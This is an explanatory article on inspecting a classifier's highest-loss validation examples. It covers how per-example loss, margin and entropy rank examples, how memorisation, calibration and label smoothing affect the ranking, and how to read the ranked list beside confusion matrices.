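# Inspecting the highest-loss validation examples of a classifier: how to do it and what it can reveal

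## The practice, and the terms needed to follow it

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as a photograph to a species or an email to spam or not spam. After training one, practitioners often take examples not used in training, sort them by how badly the classifier's answers fit their labels, and read through them starting with the worst. This takes minutes with a small dataset. The worst examples tend to be odd in some way, and practitioners have to find out what is odd about each.

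fast.ai, an organisation that teaches deep learning in free online courses, demonstrated the practice in *Lesson 2* (2019). The lecturer, Jeremy Howard, had gathered a few hundred pictures through Google's image search and trained a classifier to tell black bears, grizzly bears and teddy bears apart. It trained on 473 pictures, and another 141 stayed out of the training so that Howard could check the result on them. The error rate came to 1.4%, a mistake or two in 141. Howard then sorted the 141 by loss and went through them five at a time. The first screen held a picture of something that was no kind of bear. So did the second. On the third Howard threw out two more and let a teddy bear stay. The rule for stopping was informal: keep going until a couple of screens in a row look fine. That makes some twenty-five pictures, about four of them junk.

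The error rate did not reveal the junk images. The classifier made at most two mistakes in the whole set, so its prediction must have matched the label on at least two of the four pictures that Howard deleted. Presumably the image search had returned some unrelated object for "teddy bear", and the classifier also predicted teddy bear, with less than its usual confidence, so the prediction counted as correct.

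### Probabilities, losses and tables

For each input, the classifier gives every class a predicted probability, and these probabilities add up to one. For one photograph, they might be 0.70 for black bear, 0.25 for grizzly and 0.05 for teddy. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, here black bear. The recorded label is the one stored in the dataset, and it is a wrong label if careful review rejects it.

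Howard's 473 pictures were the training set, the examples the training procedure uses to adjust the classifier. The other 141 were the validation set, which developers use to compare versions and look for faults. A careful project also keeps a test set, say another hundred pictures, which nobody uses for either purpose, so that it can give a fair estimate of final performance. Any example outside the training set is a held-out example. A large classifier can memorise its training examples, including any wrong labels, so its losses on them can be misleadingly low.

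The per-example loss is the cross-entropy loss of a single example:

loss = −ln(probability the classifier gave to the recorded label)

If the recorded label of the photograph above is black bear, its loss is −ln 0.70, or 0.36. With the same prediction, the loss is 1.39 if the recorded label is grizzly and 3.00 if it is teddy. Every tenfold drop in the probability of the recorded label adds 2.3 to the loss. Sorting the held-out examples from highest to lowest loss gives the high-loss list.

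A correctly classified example can still rank high on that list. With three classes, the winning class always has a probability of at least one third, so a correctly classified image can have a loss as high as ln 3, about 1.10. A misclassified image has a loss of at least ln 2, about 0.69, because some other class got at least as much probability as the recorded label. An image with a loss between those two values may be classified correctly or incorrectly. In Calvin University's exercise *Classifier Diagnostics*, students display the twelve highest-loss images of a classifier that is 99.6% accurate, and must explain why some of the images it classified correctly have a loss at all. The overlap widens as the number of classes grows. ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in this research, has 1,000 classes, so a correctly classified image can have a loss as high as 6.91, though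 few come near it.

The usual companion to the list is the confusion matrix, a table that counts examples by recorded label and predicted class. Here is an invented one, for a worse bear classifier than Howard's:

| Recorded label | Predicted black | Predicted grizzly | Predicted teddy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black bear | 44 | 6 | 0 | 50 |
| Grizzly bear | 4 | 40 | 1 | 45 |
| Teddy bear | 0 | 0 | 46 | 46 |

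The diagonal holds the 130 pictures on which prediction and recorded label agree, an accuracy of 92%. Precision for a class is the share of its predictions that match the recorded label. The classifier predicted black bear 48 times and 44 of those match, so precision is 92%. Recall is the share of pictures with a given recorded label that the classifier assigns to that class. Of the 50 pictures labeled black bear, it predicted black bear for 44, so recall is 88%. Metrics like these, calculated separately for each class, are called per-class metrics, and they all treat the recorded labels as correct.

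### Where the practice comes from

The idea seems to have no clear originator. *Clean labels using your model loss*, a tutorial for the data-labelling tool Rubrix, calls the trick "not new" and credits fast.ai's software and a tweet by Andrej Karpathy, two sources that many practitioners would also name.

The software is fastai, the programming library that accompanies the courses. Its function `plot_top_losses` displays the examples with the highest losses, and `top_losses` returns the whole dataset, highest loss first. *Interpretation of Predictions*, the library's documentation page, groups both functions with the confusion matrix and `most_confused`, which lists the pairs of classes the classifier mixes up most. In the 2019 lecture, Howard called this pairing of a human expert with a trained classifier perhaps "the most useful skill" and said that very few people taught it or published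 on it.

Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, published the long blog post *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019) in April 2019. The recipe begins with spending hours looking through thousands of examples before writing any network code. It later recommends looking at the network's mispredictions, then sorting the data by anything that comes to mind, such as the type of label or the number of annotations, to look at the outliers, which "almost always uncover some bugs". Karpathy doesn't list loss among the things to sort by, but uses it in another check. An untrained network with no preference among three classes should start at a loss of ln 3, and a different figure points to a mistake in the setup. Karpathy recommended sorting by loss in a one-sentence tweet on 2 October 2020, later included among the favourites in *fave tweets wall*. The tweet says that anyone who sorts a dataset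 this way is "guaranteed to find something unexpected, strange and helpful", an enthusiastic claim from a practitioner with no measurements to support it.

In *Machine Learning Yearning*, Andrew Ng (2022) recommends a similar practice, error analysis, which uses misclassified examples rather than the highest-loss ones. Developers gather about 100 misclassified examples from the validation set (Ng's "dev set") and count how many there are of each kind of mistake. Suppose a cat detector is 90% accurate and a colleague wants to spend a month improving it on dog images. If 5 of the 100 mistakes are dogs, fixing all the dog mistakes would raise accuracy to at most 90.5%. If 50 are dogs, accuracy could reach 95%. Ng estimates a minute per image, or under two hours in all, but in a lecture, *Carrying out error analysis*, he estimates five to ten minutes in total.

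Ng's procedure does not rank the mistakes. An unranked sample gives a fair estimate of how common each kind of mistake is. The top of a high-loss list can't do this, because it favours whatever produces extreme losses, but it reaches the strangest cases faster. Teachers have since merged the two methods. *Data-centric Evaluation of ML Models* (2023), a set of MIT lecture slides, calls sorting by loss "error analysis" and follows it with a search for clusters among the worst examples. The aim is to find a group on which the classifier does badly, where a group is a set of examples that share some describable property, such as pictures from one sensor. In *Improve Agentic Performance with Evals and Error Analysis, Part 1* (October 2025), Ng was still complaining that developers underrate error analysis, this time in work on AI agents.

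### What can lie behind a high loss

Most people who inspect high-loss examples hope to find wrong labels. The Rubrix tutorial ranks the training examples, rather than held-out ones, of a classifier that sorts news reports into four topics. The report with the highest loss, 8.83, describes two bombs in Baghdad that killed at least 16 people, but its recorded label is sports. A loss of 8.83 means that the classifier gave sports a probability of about 1 in 7,000. Other wrong labels take an expert to spot. For *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022), five reviewers examined all 676 apparent mistakes that one large classifier made on 20,000 ImageNet photographs. In one case the recorded label was bee, but the classifier's prediction of fly was correct because the insect was a bee-fly, which is a kind of fly.

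Wrong labels do not always have the highest losses, though. Howard expected them to because a classifier's prediction is very unlikely to match a wrong label with high confidence. This reasoning holds for scattered mistakes but can fail for systematic label errors, which are wrong labels that follow a pattern in the inputs. Howard also made an exception for "biased" noise. In *Cleaning up incorrectly labeled data*, Ng describes a labeller who consistently marks white dogs as cats. A classifier can learn that pattern as easily as any other, and the white dogs then get low losses.

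An ambiguous input has more than one defensible answer, or none that anyone could be sure of, as with a blurry picture. Vasudevan and colleagues found a photograph labelled "tape player" that the classifier had called "cassette", and the reviewers accepted both answers. ImageNet stores only one label per photograph, so the scoring counts a defensible second answer as wrong. Some classes also overlap, so the reviewers had to merge "missile" with "projectile missile". *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), which describes a new relabelling of ImageNet's validation images, treats missing second labels and overlapping classes as problems separate from plain label errors.

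Some inputs fall outside the label set. Howard's non-bears are the simple case, since every label available to the classifier was wrong. In one ImageNet photograph, the classifier predicted hamster for a chinchilla, an animal for which ImageNet has no class. The recorded label was syringe, presumably for something else in the picture. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) reports a relabelling of 625 ImageNet classes in which about 5% of the images had no correct label among the 1,000 available.

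ImageNet's photographs came largely from the web, and web pictures seldom arrive with one tidy subject.

A correctly labeled input of a rare kind can still get a high loss because the training set contained few examples like it. Vasudevan and colleagues show a stove that the classifier classified as a hamper. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) starts from the observation that classifiers tend to be under-confident on correctly labeled examples from the rarer regions of the data, which software for detecting wrong labels can confuse with mislabeled examples.

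A high loss can also come from broken preprocessing, a fault in the code that prepares an input for the classifier, for example by cropping a picture or splitting a text into pieces. Howard noticed that some of the bear pictures had been oddly cropped. If a crop removes the bear altogether, the loss may be high while the original file looks flawless, and a person who opens only the original will blame the classifier. Karpathy therefore recommends displaying the data exactly as it enters the network. Bugs in code like this are rarely obvious. Rubrix's tutorial contains one that affects the displayed probabilities. It scales them across a batch of articles instead of across the four topics, so those for the Baghdad report add up to about 0.06 rather than 1. The losses are unaffected because a separate line of code computes them.

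A spurious feature is a property that predicts the label in the dataset but is not what the task is about. For example, a classifier labeled an ImageNet photograph of a desk, a monitor and a mouse "desktop computer", though there was no computer in the picture. The reviewers put 13.8% of the 378 mistakes they confirmed into this category. They judged by looking at the pictures and did not test what the classifier relied on, so these cases are plausible but unconfirmed.

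The size of the loss depends more on the classifier's overconfidence than on the mistake itself. In the fast.ai forum thread *Understanding why plot_top_losses shows a probability of 1.00 for the class*, a user posted a photograph of a Ragdoll cat that a classifier had mistaken for a Birman, a similar breed. The loss was 5.14, so the classifier had given the Ragdoll class a probability of about 0.6%. If it had given that class 30% and made the same mistake, the loss would have been 1.20, and the photograph might have been too far down the list for anyone to see it.

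You can't tell these causes apart from the loss alone, because it depends only on the probability of the recorded label. An overconfident classifier can give a Ragdoll a loss of 5.14, and an excellent one could give a mislabelled Birman the same loss. Other scores have similar limits. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) compares a picture of a mole wrongly labelled melanoma with a correctly labelled one that was hard to learn. Entropy, which measures how evenly a classifier spreads its probability over the classes, could not reliably separate them. Agreement among classifiers is not conclusive either. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) found wrong labels on 61% of the ImageNet images that all 66 classifiers in one test got wrong, so many of the shared errors had another cause.

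A person has to inspect the examples, and this can take effort. Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed 676 apparent mistakes and found that 298 were correct answers, unclear cases or faults in the recorded label. One of the correct answers was "taxi", for a car whose only visible sign of being a taxi was its yellow paint. The reviewers recognised a bridge in the background, worked out which city it was in, and searched for pictures of that city's taxis until they found the same car model with the same style of licence plate.

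## Ranking the examples: which data and which score

A few choices made when ranking the examples by loss decide which ones end up at the top. The losses should be computed with training stopped and the classifier in evaluation mode, because some parts of a neural network act at random during training and would give the same picture a different loss each time. Augmentation, the random cropping, flipping and recolouring that gives a classifier more varied pictures to learn from, should also be off. Otherwise, a random crop can cut off the bear, just as faulty preprocessing can.

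The next step is to run the held-out examples through the classifier and compute a separate loss for each. Training code usually doesn't do this by default. In PyTorch, a widely used programming library, the loss function *CrossEntropyLoss* returns the average over a batch unless its `reduction` option is set to `none`. An average of 0.05 over 64 pictures is low, but one of them could still have a loss of 3.

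The last step is to sort the losses from highest to lowest, keeping an identifier such as a file name or row number with each one. The `top_losses` function in fastai gives each example's position in the dataset and, according to *Interpretation of Predictions*, can add the file path. The logits, the raw outputs (one per class) that the network turns into probabilities, are also worth storing, because they can be used to compute other scores later without running the classifier again.

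### Loss, margin and entropy

The loss depends on the probability of the recorded label like this:

| Probability of the recorded label | Loss |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 1.61 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 |

The loss rises steeply as the probability assigned to the recorded label approaches zero, so the top of the list consists of examples where the classifier gave that label almost no probability.

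A correct prediction can rank above a mistake, as with the three classes of bear. Suppose a classifier with ten classes gives one picture's recorded label a probability of 0.2 and spreads the other 0.8 evenly, about 0.09 per class. The prediction is correct, but its loss is 1.61. For another picture, the recorded label gets 0.45 and a rival gets 0.50. This prediction is wrong, but its loss is only 0.80, so it ranks lower. Anyone who wants to see only mistakes can select the misclassified examples and then sort them by loss. With two classes this problem can't occur, because a correct prediction always gives the recorded label a probability above one half.

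Another way to put mistakes first is to sort by margin, which is the probability of the recorded label minus the highest probability of any other class. The margin is negative exactly when the classifier is wrong (ties aside). It is +0.11 for the first picture above and −0.05 for the second, so sorting from the lowest margin up puts the misclassified second picture ahead of the first, while sorting by loss put it behind. Plain misclassification is a cruder measure than margin or loss because it treats a near miss the same as a confident mistake.

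Entropy, the sum of −p ln p over all the classes, measures how spread out the probabilities are. The first picture has an entropy of 2.26, close to the maximum of 2.30 for ten classes, and the second has 0.96 if the remaining classes share the leftover 0.05 equally. The calculation doesn't use the recorded label, which is a serious drawback when looking for wrong labels. If a classifier is nearly certain that the report on the Baghdad bombs, whose recorded label is "sports", belongs under world news, the entropy is close to zero and the report goes to the bottom of the list.

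Kuan and Mueller (2022), in *Model-Agnostic Label Quality Scoring to Detect Real-World Label Errors*, measured how much this matters. One of their scores, "self-confidence", is simply the probability of the recorded label, so sorting by it from the lowest up reproduces the high-loss list exactly. They looked at the 100 most suspicious examples under each score and calculated the lift, meaning how many times more common wrong labels were there than in the dataset as a whole. Their datasets included CIFAR-10N, a set of small pictures in ten classes with labels from ordinary human annotators, and Food-101N, pictures of dishes from the web. These are the lifts for the most accurate of their five networks:

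| Score | Food-101N | CIFAR-10N, worst labels | CIFAR-10N, combined labels | CIFAR-10, artificial errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 4.99 | 2.49 | 11.10 | 5.01 |
| Margin | 4.45 | 2.49 | 11.10 | 5.01 |
| Entropy | 5.37 | 1.84 | 5.77 | 0.10 |

In CIFAR-10N, about 40% of the "worst" labels are wrong, as are about 9% of the combined labels, which pool several annotators' answers. At those rates, loss and margin reached the highest possible lifts, 2.49 and 11.10, because all 100 labels they picked were wrong. Entropy found about half as many errors in the combined labels, and it did ten times worse than random selection on the artificial errors. Those errors are swapped labels, many of them presumably on clear pictures, where the classifier is confident.

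Food-101N is the exception, with entropy slightly ahead in the top 100, though it fell well behind over a longer list (a lift of 2.81 against 3.80 for loss). Kuan and Mueller found that a score combining entropy with the label's probability did relatively well on datasets with many pictures that belong to no class, which may partly explain entropy's lead here. On their fifth dataset, handwritten Roman numerals, loss had a lift of 5.78 and margin 4.34. Loss is therefore a sensible default and margin a reasonable second choice, but entropy alone is a poor way to find wrong labels.

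### Why training examples mislead

Most of the data in a project is training data, but ranking it by loss can mislead because a classifier can memorise it. *When Do Curricula Work?* (2020) followed the training losses of a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10. For part of training, ranking the images by loss gave much the same order as other measures of difficulty. After 180 epochs (passes through the training set), the agreement was gone, probably because the network had memorised the images and its loss on each was almost zero.

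In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (November 2026), Li, Fan and colleagues measured how memorisation affects the search for wrong labels. They trained two image classifiers, ViT-S and ConvNeXt-T, on the worst CIFAR-10N labels for 40 epochs. By the end, the classifiers had learned the mistakes and predicted the recorded label for 99–100% of the examples with wrong labels.

The usual measure of how well a score separates two groups is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen mislabeled example has a higher loss than a randomly chosen correctly labeled one. An AUC of 1 is perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. After two epochs, the loss had an AUC of 0.98 for both classifiers. After 40 epochs, it had fallen to 0.76 for ViT-S and 0.74 for ConvNeXt-T. Two other scores, both based on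 the size of each example's gradient, fell to between 0.73 and 0.75.

An AUC of 0.75 means that in one out of four pairs of a correctly labelled and a wrongly labelled example, the correctly labelled one has the higher loss. Even so, when Li and colleagues removed the training examples with the highest losses under the final ViT-S model, about 69% of them had wrong labels, compared with 40% of the whole set. Far fewer wrong labels could be found by listing misclassified examples late in training. ViT-S misclassified 39.5% of 5,000 training examples after two epochs, close to the 39.4% that had wrong labels, but only 0.6%, or about 30 examples, after 40 epochs. The loss was less useful for text, where its average AUC after training was 0.56 over nine combinations of language model and dataset.

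Li and colleagues' own remedy, the label-swap audit, uses the gradient of each example's loss. The gradient lists how much, and in which direction, each parameter of the network would have to change to alter that loss. As the network learns a wrong label, the gradient shrinks, but its pattern across the parameters survives. The audit works like this:

1. Take the absolute values of an example's gradient and scale them so that they add up to one.
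2. Average these patterns over all the examples that share a recorded label, to get a typical pattern for each class.
3. Find the other class whose typical pattern is closest to the example's own, and recompute the example's pattern with that class as its label.
4. Flag the example if the new label fits better than the recorded one.

A cat labeled "dog" has a pattern that fits neither the typical dog nor the typical cat, but changing the label to "cat" makes the pattern look more like a typical cat's. On the worst CIFAR-10N labels, the audit had an AUC of 0.965 with ViT-S and 0.954 with ConvNeXt-T, after the same 40 epochs of training that had made the loss a poor score for finding wrong labels. It flagged 72% and 61% of the wrong labels, respectively, and 97–98% of the labels it flagged were wrong. Checking 5,000 images took under half a minute. The audit did worse on text, where its average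 AUC was 0.72.

The audit is most useful to someone who has only a finished classifier and its training set. For people who train their own classifier, it is easier to save a copy early in training. The plain loss from the two-epoch copy did slightly better than the audit of the final model.

### Cross-validation

Ranking only held-out examples avoids memorisation but leaves most of the dataset unchecked. Howard's validation set held 141 of 614 bear pictures. Cross-validation extends the ranking to the whole dataset. With five equal parts, for example, you train a classifier on four of them and compute losses on the fifth, then repeat this with a new classifier for each of the other parts. This gives every example an out-of-sample loss, from a classifier that never trained on it, and the five sets of losses can go into a single list. Cleanlab, a software package for finding wrong labels,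 recommends cross-validation in its documentation, and Kuan and Mueller ranked their examples this way. Confident learning, a method for estimating which labels are wrong and how many, uses the same out-of-sample probabilities.

On the worst CIFAR-10N labels, Li and colleagues got an AUC of 0.967 with a four-part split, compared with 0.76 using losses on memorised examples. The split required four more training runs, which took about 23 minutes in total on one graphics processor.

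Even with cross-validation, the classifiers train on some wrong labels, though not on the ones they are scoring, and overfitting those labels seems to make errors harder to find. In *An Empirical Study of Automated Mislabel Detection in Real World Vision Datasets*, Srikanth, Irvin and colleagues (2023) gave each CIFAR-10 image a 60% chance of having its label replaced at random. They then looked for the wrong labels with confident learning, starting from a large pretrained network. The F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) was 0.77 when they retrained the whole network, but 0.97 when they left it unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its output. They suggest that full retraining overfitted the wrong labels. With labels from human annotators, full retraining did slightly better, so it carries a risk but isn't always worse.

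Near-identical examples in different parts cause a related problem, because a classifier can memorise a wrong label from one copy and repeat it on the other.

Systematic label errors are harder to detect. Li and colleagues also changed 40% of the labels in certain classes to one fixed, similar class, such as from truck to automobile. The AUC of the out-of-sample probabilities dropped to 0.92 on CIFAR-10 and 0.69 on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes. Holding examples out does not help much when the model learns the same mistake from the other examples. The label-swap audit did better, with AUCs of 0.99 and 0.94.

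Five-fold cross-validation produces five classifiers, none of which is the one you plan to use. Their losses are fine for cleaning a dataset, but to find out where a particular classifier fails, you need its own losses on examples it was not trained on.

### Temperature and calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the predictions it makes with a probability of 0.8 should be correct. Neural networks are often overconfident. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) describes a simple fix called temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by the same positive number, the temperature. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. The highest logit remains the highest, so the predictions and the accuracy stay the same.

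The order of the high-loss list may not. Let g be the logit of some other class minus the logit of the recorded label. The loss is then

loss = ln(1 + the sum of e^(g/T) over all the other classes)

With two classes there is only one g. The larger it is, the higher the loss, whatever the temperature, so the order never changes. With more classes it can. Take one example with a single rival class 3 logits above the recorded label, and another with two rivals that are each 2.5 above it, and suppose that all the other classes are too far down to matter:

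| Example | Loss at T = 1 | Loss at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One rival, 3 logits above | 3.05 | 6.00 |
| Two rivals, each 2.5 logits above | 3.23 | 5.70 |

At a temperature of 1, the two rivals together add more to the loss than the single stronger one. At 0.5, the gaps double to 6 and 5, and the single stronger rival adds more. The order flips at a temperature of about 0.72. An overconfident classifier needs a temperature above 1, and the table shows this case when read from right to left. Raw gaps of 6 and 5 give losses of 6.00 and 5.70, and a temperature of 2 changes the losses to 3.05 and 3.23. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives a four-class example in which ranking three images by the probability of their predicted class produces a different order at each of three temperatures.

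In practice the reshuffling seems to be minor. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, ranked predictions by confidence and measured how well this separated right answers from wrong ones. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling made the probabilities much better calibrated but barely improved the ranking. Averaging five separately trained networks improved the ranking most. The ranking didn't use the recorded labels, so the result applies to high-loss lists only by analogy, but the formula gives no reason to expect loss to behave very differently.

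Other kinds of calibration can change even a two-class list. Platt scaling, for example, rescales the logit and adds a constant to it. If a spam filter is underconfident about spam, the constant raises the spam probability of every message, which lowers the loss of messages labeled "spam" and raises the loss of those labeled "legitimate". The order within each label stays the same, but the "legitimate" messages move up the list relative to the "spam" ones.

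*Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* tested whether calibration helps on 19 text and tabular datasets labeled by rough rules. Between 3% and 50% of the labels were wrong. The researchers trained simple linear classifiers, ranked the training examples by loss and by three other scores, removed the most suspicious ones, retrained, and measured the loss on a clean test set. When they ranked by loss, Platt scaling beat no calibration on 16 datasets, tied on two and lost on one. Isotonic regression, a more flexible method, won on 14, tied on two and lost on three. The gain was sometimes large. On a set of Amazon reviews with 25% wrong labels, the test loss was 0.63 with no filtering, 0.58 after filtering with uncalibrated losses and 0.36 with calibrated ones. Removing exactly the mislabeled examples would have given 0.33.

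Much of the benefit of calibration probably came from treating rare classes more fairly. Without calibration, the removed examples came disproportionately from the smaller classes. In a collection of text messages that was 90% legitimate, the five most suspicious examples under an uncalibrated margin score were all labeled "spam", and three of them were spam. After calibration, the top five included two spam messages mislabeled as legitimate. Calibration began to help with a few dozen held-out examples.

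All of this evidence is indirect for someone reading a list by hand, because the study judged rankings by how well a retrained classifier did and didn't count the wrong labels near the top. Still, if one rare class fills the first few screens, it is worth calibrating and sorting again before concluding that its labels are bad.

### Weights, smoothing and several models

The ranking should use the unweighted loss, even if the classifier was trained with class weights. With class weights, PyTorch multiplies each example's loss by a number that depends on its recorded label, usually to make rare classes count for more. If a rare class has a weight of 10, an example whose recorded label got a probability of 0.7 has a weighted loss of 3.57. An example from a class with a weight of 1 needs a probability below 0.03 to match that. Sorting by the weighted loss therefore fills the top of the list with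 rare-class examples, many of them correctly classified. The weights still affect the unweighted loss, because they pushed the classifier towards the rare classes during training.

Label smoothing can reverse the ranking of two correct predictions. It replaces the recorded label with a mixture, for instance 90% the recorded label and 10% spread evenly over all the classes, which penalizes the classifier for being too sure. Suppose there are ten classes and two correct predictions. The first assigns a probability of 0.91 to the recorded label and 0.01 to each other class, and the second assigns 0.9991 and 0.0001. Their plain losses are 0.09 and 0.001, but their smoothed losses are 0.50 and 0.83, so the more confident prediction ranks as worse. Here too, the remedy is to rank by the plain loss.

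Smoothing also changes the classifier itself. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) compared networks that differed only in the amount of smoothing and found that more smoothing made confidence a worse guide to which predictions were right. On ImageNet, a user who wanted at most 1% errors among the accepted predictions had to reject nearly all predictions. Xia and colleagues trace this to the training gradients: smoothing holds down the highest logit more when the prediction is likely to be right than when it is likely to be wrong. They didn't study rankings that use the recorded label, and the effect on those is hard to predict. But smoothing is so common in ImageNet training that papers often don't mention it, so anyone who ranks examples with a downloaded classifier should find out how it was trained.

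A second training run with the same data and settings gives a different list, because training starts from random numbers. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) measured this effect for a score closely related to the loss, the length of the vector of differences between the predicted probabilities and the recorded label, taken early in training. The score's reliability, which is the share of the variation between examples that would reappear with a new random start, was 0.55 on CIFAR-10 and 0.58 on CIFAR-100 for a single run, so nearly half of the variation was due to chance.

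Averaging scores over several runs makes them more reliable. If one run has reliability r, a standard formula predicts that the average of K runs has reliability Kr / (1 + (K − 1)r). Starting from 0.55, three runs give 0.79 and five give 0.86. Individual positions can still move a lot. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, trained the same network 40 times on CIFAR-10 and compared averages over different sets of five runs. Depending on the score, the typical example moved by 1,500 to 5,000 places out of 50,000 (3–10%). The scores of hard examples generally varied more from run to run than those of easy ones, so the difference between 20th and 200th place means little.

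You can average the losses from several classifiers or take the loss of their average probability, and the two can rank examples differently. Suppose one classifier gives the recorded label a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.001. The average of the two losses is 3.80, but the loss of the average probability is only 1.38. Averaging losses pushes an example up the list if even one classifier gives its label a very low probability, which is useful for a search that should miss as little as possible. Kuan and Mueller, who combined five different kinds of network, found that a plain average often did worse than the best single network. Giving the more accurate networks more weight fixed this. A variant that takes less compute uses one classifier and averages its predictions over several altered copies of each picture. Srikanth and colleagues found that this helped nearly every method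 they tried, though for most of them it raised F1 by less than 0.03.

Averaging each example's score across several classifiers suits a search for wrong labels because it reduces the effect of any one classifier's quirks. But a check of a classifier before people rely on it should reveal that classifier's quirks, which an average over five others could hide.

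## Reading the ranking beside the confusion matrix and per-class metrics

Reading the highest-loss examples before checking the confusion matrix can mislead, because the top of the list is a poor guide to how common each kind of mistake is. The matrix and per-class metrics show those frequencies. The list shows the individual images and whether the classifier was 51% or 99.9% sure, which the matrix and metrics do not.

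Practitioners generally use both metrics and individual examples in some form. For *Zeno* (2023), Cabrera, Fu and colleagues interviewed 18 people who build machine learning systems. All 18 worked to improve aggregate metrics, such as accuracy over the whole dataset, and also tried their models on specific real-world cases. Research papers seem to combine the two less often. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (2022), a review of 200 papers, notes that they typically include no concrete examples of what a model did and no analysis of its errors, though this was an impression from reading them and not a count.

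### A screening test with 99% accuracy

Suppose a classifier screens 10,000 people for a disease that 100 of them have. It predicts "positive" when it gives that class a probability of at least one half. This is an invented example:

| Recorded label | Predicted positive | Predicted negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Negative | 60 | 9,840 | 9,900 |

The accuracy is 99%, which you could also get by calling everyone negative. For the positive class, recall is 60% and precision is 50%.

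For the 40 patients it missed, the classifier gave the recorded label a probability between 0.30 and 0.45, so their losses range from 0.80 to 1.20. It was much more confident in the 60 false alarms, giving the recorded label, "negative", a probability below 0.006 each time, so those losses are all above 5. The false alarms therefore fill the top 60 places in the ranking. The example in *Interpretation of Predictions* displays nine pictures at a time. At that rate, the first missed patient appears near the end of the seventh screen, and most people would have stopped by then, convinced that the classifier's problem is false alarms.

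The average loss is skewed in the same way, because the false alarms add more than 300 to the total and the missed patients at most 48. MIT's lecture slides warn that an average can under-represent severe failures on rare examples, and suggest averaging within each class instead. If we assume a typical loss of 1 for a false alarm and 5 for a missed patient, and ignore the loss on all other examples, the average is about 0.4 for the positives and 0.03 for the negatives, which makes the positives look like the problem.

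Software often colours the cells of the matrix by count, which makes 40 and 60 hard to see beside 9,840. Görtler, Wongsuphasawat and colleagues (2021) point out in *Neo* that this gets worse as a classifier improves, because the mistakes it stops making move to the diagonal. One remedy is to divide each row by its total. The diagonal then shows recall, and the missed patients make up 40% of their row and the false alarms 0.6% of theirs. Dividing each column by its total instead puts precision on the diagonal, and the same 60 false alarms make up half of the "predicted positive" column. Both percentages are correct, since 0.6% of healthy people get a false alarm and half of the people who test positive are healthy.

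Görtler and colleagues also surveyed 20 practitioners at Apple, all regular users of confusion matrices. Eleven said that seeing other metrics alongside the matrix was important, which makes sense because the matrix can look very different depending on what its counts are divided by.

Neither the confusion matrix nor the ranked list by itself shows variation within a class. If all 40 missed patients came from one clinic, the matrix would look the same as if they came from many, and someone reading the list would find the pattern only if they noticed the clinic.

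### Ranking within each cell

The missed patients were hard to find because the list ranks different kinds of mistake together by loss. Instead, you can split the held-out examples by recorded label and predicted class, sort each cell of the confusion matrix by loss, and read a set number from the top of each. Reading the top 20 shows you the 20 highest-loss misses and the 20 highest-loss false alarms, which is fewer cases than the earlier 60, all of which were false alarms.

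A coarser version ranks examples within each recorded label. It works equally well here because the 40 missed patients have the highest losses of the 100 positives. With two classes, it also cancels the shift between labels that Platt scaling can cause. With more classes, though, one kind of confident mistake can still fill the top of a label's ranking. For example, a few black bears that the classifier was sure were teddy bears could push all the black bears it mistook for grizzlies off the first screen. A few places should also go to correct predictions, since those with the highest losses are patients whom the classifier only just caught.

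A quota for every cell becomes impractical as the number of classes grows. Ten classes have 90 possible kinds of mistake, and ImageNet's 1,000 classes have 999,000, nearly all of them empty for any decent classifier. Görtler and colleagues' tool can merge related classes, such as lemons and oranges into citrus fruit, by adding up their rows and columns. Any confusion between lemons and oranges then counts as correct, so merging is useful for choosing where to look first, but it's best to separate the classes again before reading the examples.

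Choosing cells by count alone, which is how fastai's `most_confused` function sorts them, is also risky because some errors do more harm than others. A mushroom classifier might mix up two edible species 200 times and mistake a death cap for a field mushroom three times, and those three errors should be inspected first. In the screening example, if missing a patient is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the 40 misses do as much harm as 800 false alarms, and there were only 60 false alarms. Someone who knows what happens to the patients afterwards has to choose that factor of 20.

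Few people would need special software to find the largest losses in one cell of the confusion matrix, because a table of losses, recorded labels and predictions is easy to filter and sort. fastai's `top_losses` has no option for this, but in the forum thread *Top_losses for a specific type of error (classification)*, a user who often wanted these examples posted a modified version that accepts an actual and a predicted class.

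Several tools link the confusion matrix to individual examples. In *mage* (2020), a tool for computational notebooks, clicking a cell of the matrix brings up examples that the classifier got right or wrong in that way. *ESCAPE* (2023) adds a filter for the classifier's confidence, and the tool in *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) adds measures of how difficult each example is. Earlier, Amershi, Chickering and colleagues (2015) designed *ModelTracker* to show individual examples and convey the information in the usual summary statistics in a single display. They thought that switching between building a model and analysing its errors was disruptive enough to put people off. These tools suggest that people want the two views together, but their existence doesn't show how many more faults people find that way.

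### When a confusion is really a labelling rule

In the screening example, the matrix corrected a false impression from the list. Looking at the images can also correct a false impression from the matrix. Suppose an ImageNet matrix shows a number of "bake shop" pictures classified as "bagel", and the pictures in that cell turn out to be trays of bagels with no shop in sight. Vasudevan and colleagues noted that ImageNet's "bake shop" class includes any baked goods as well as bakeries, so collecting more training pictures, the obvious response to ordinary class confusion, won't settle which label a tray of bagels should have. To learn where such classes began and ended, their reviewers looked through each class's validation images instead of relying on its definition.

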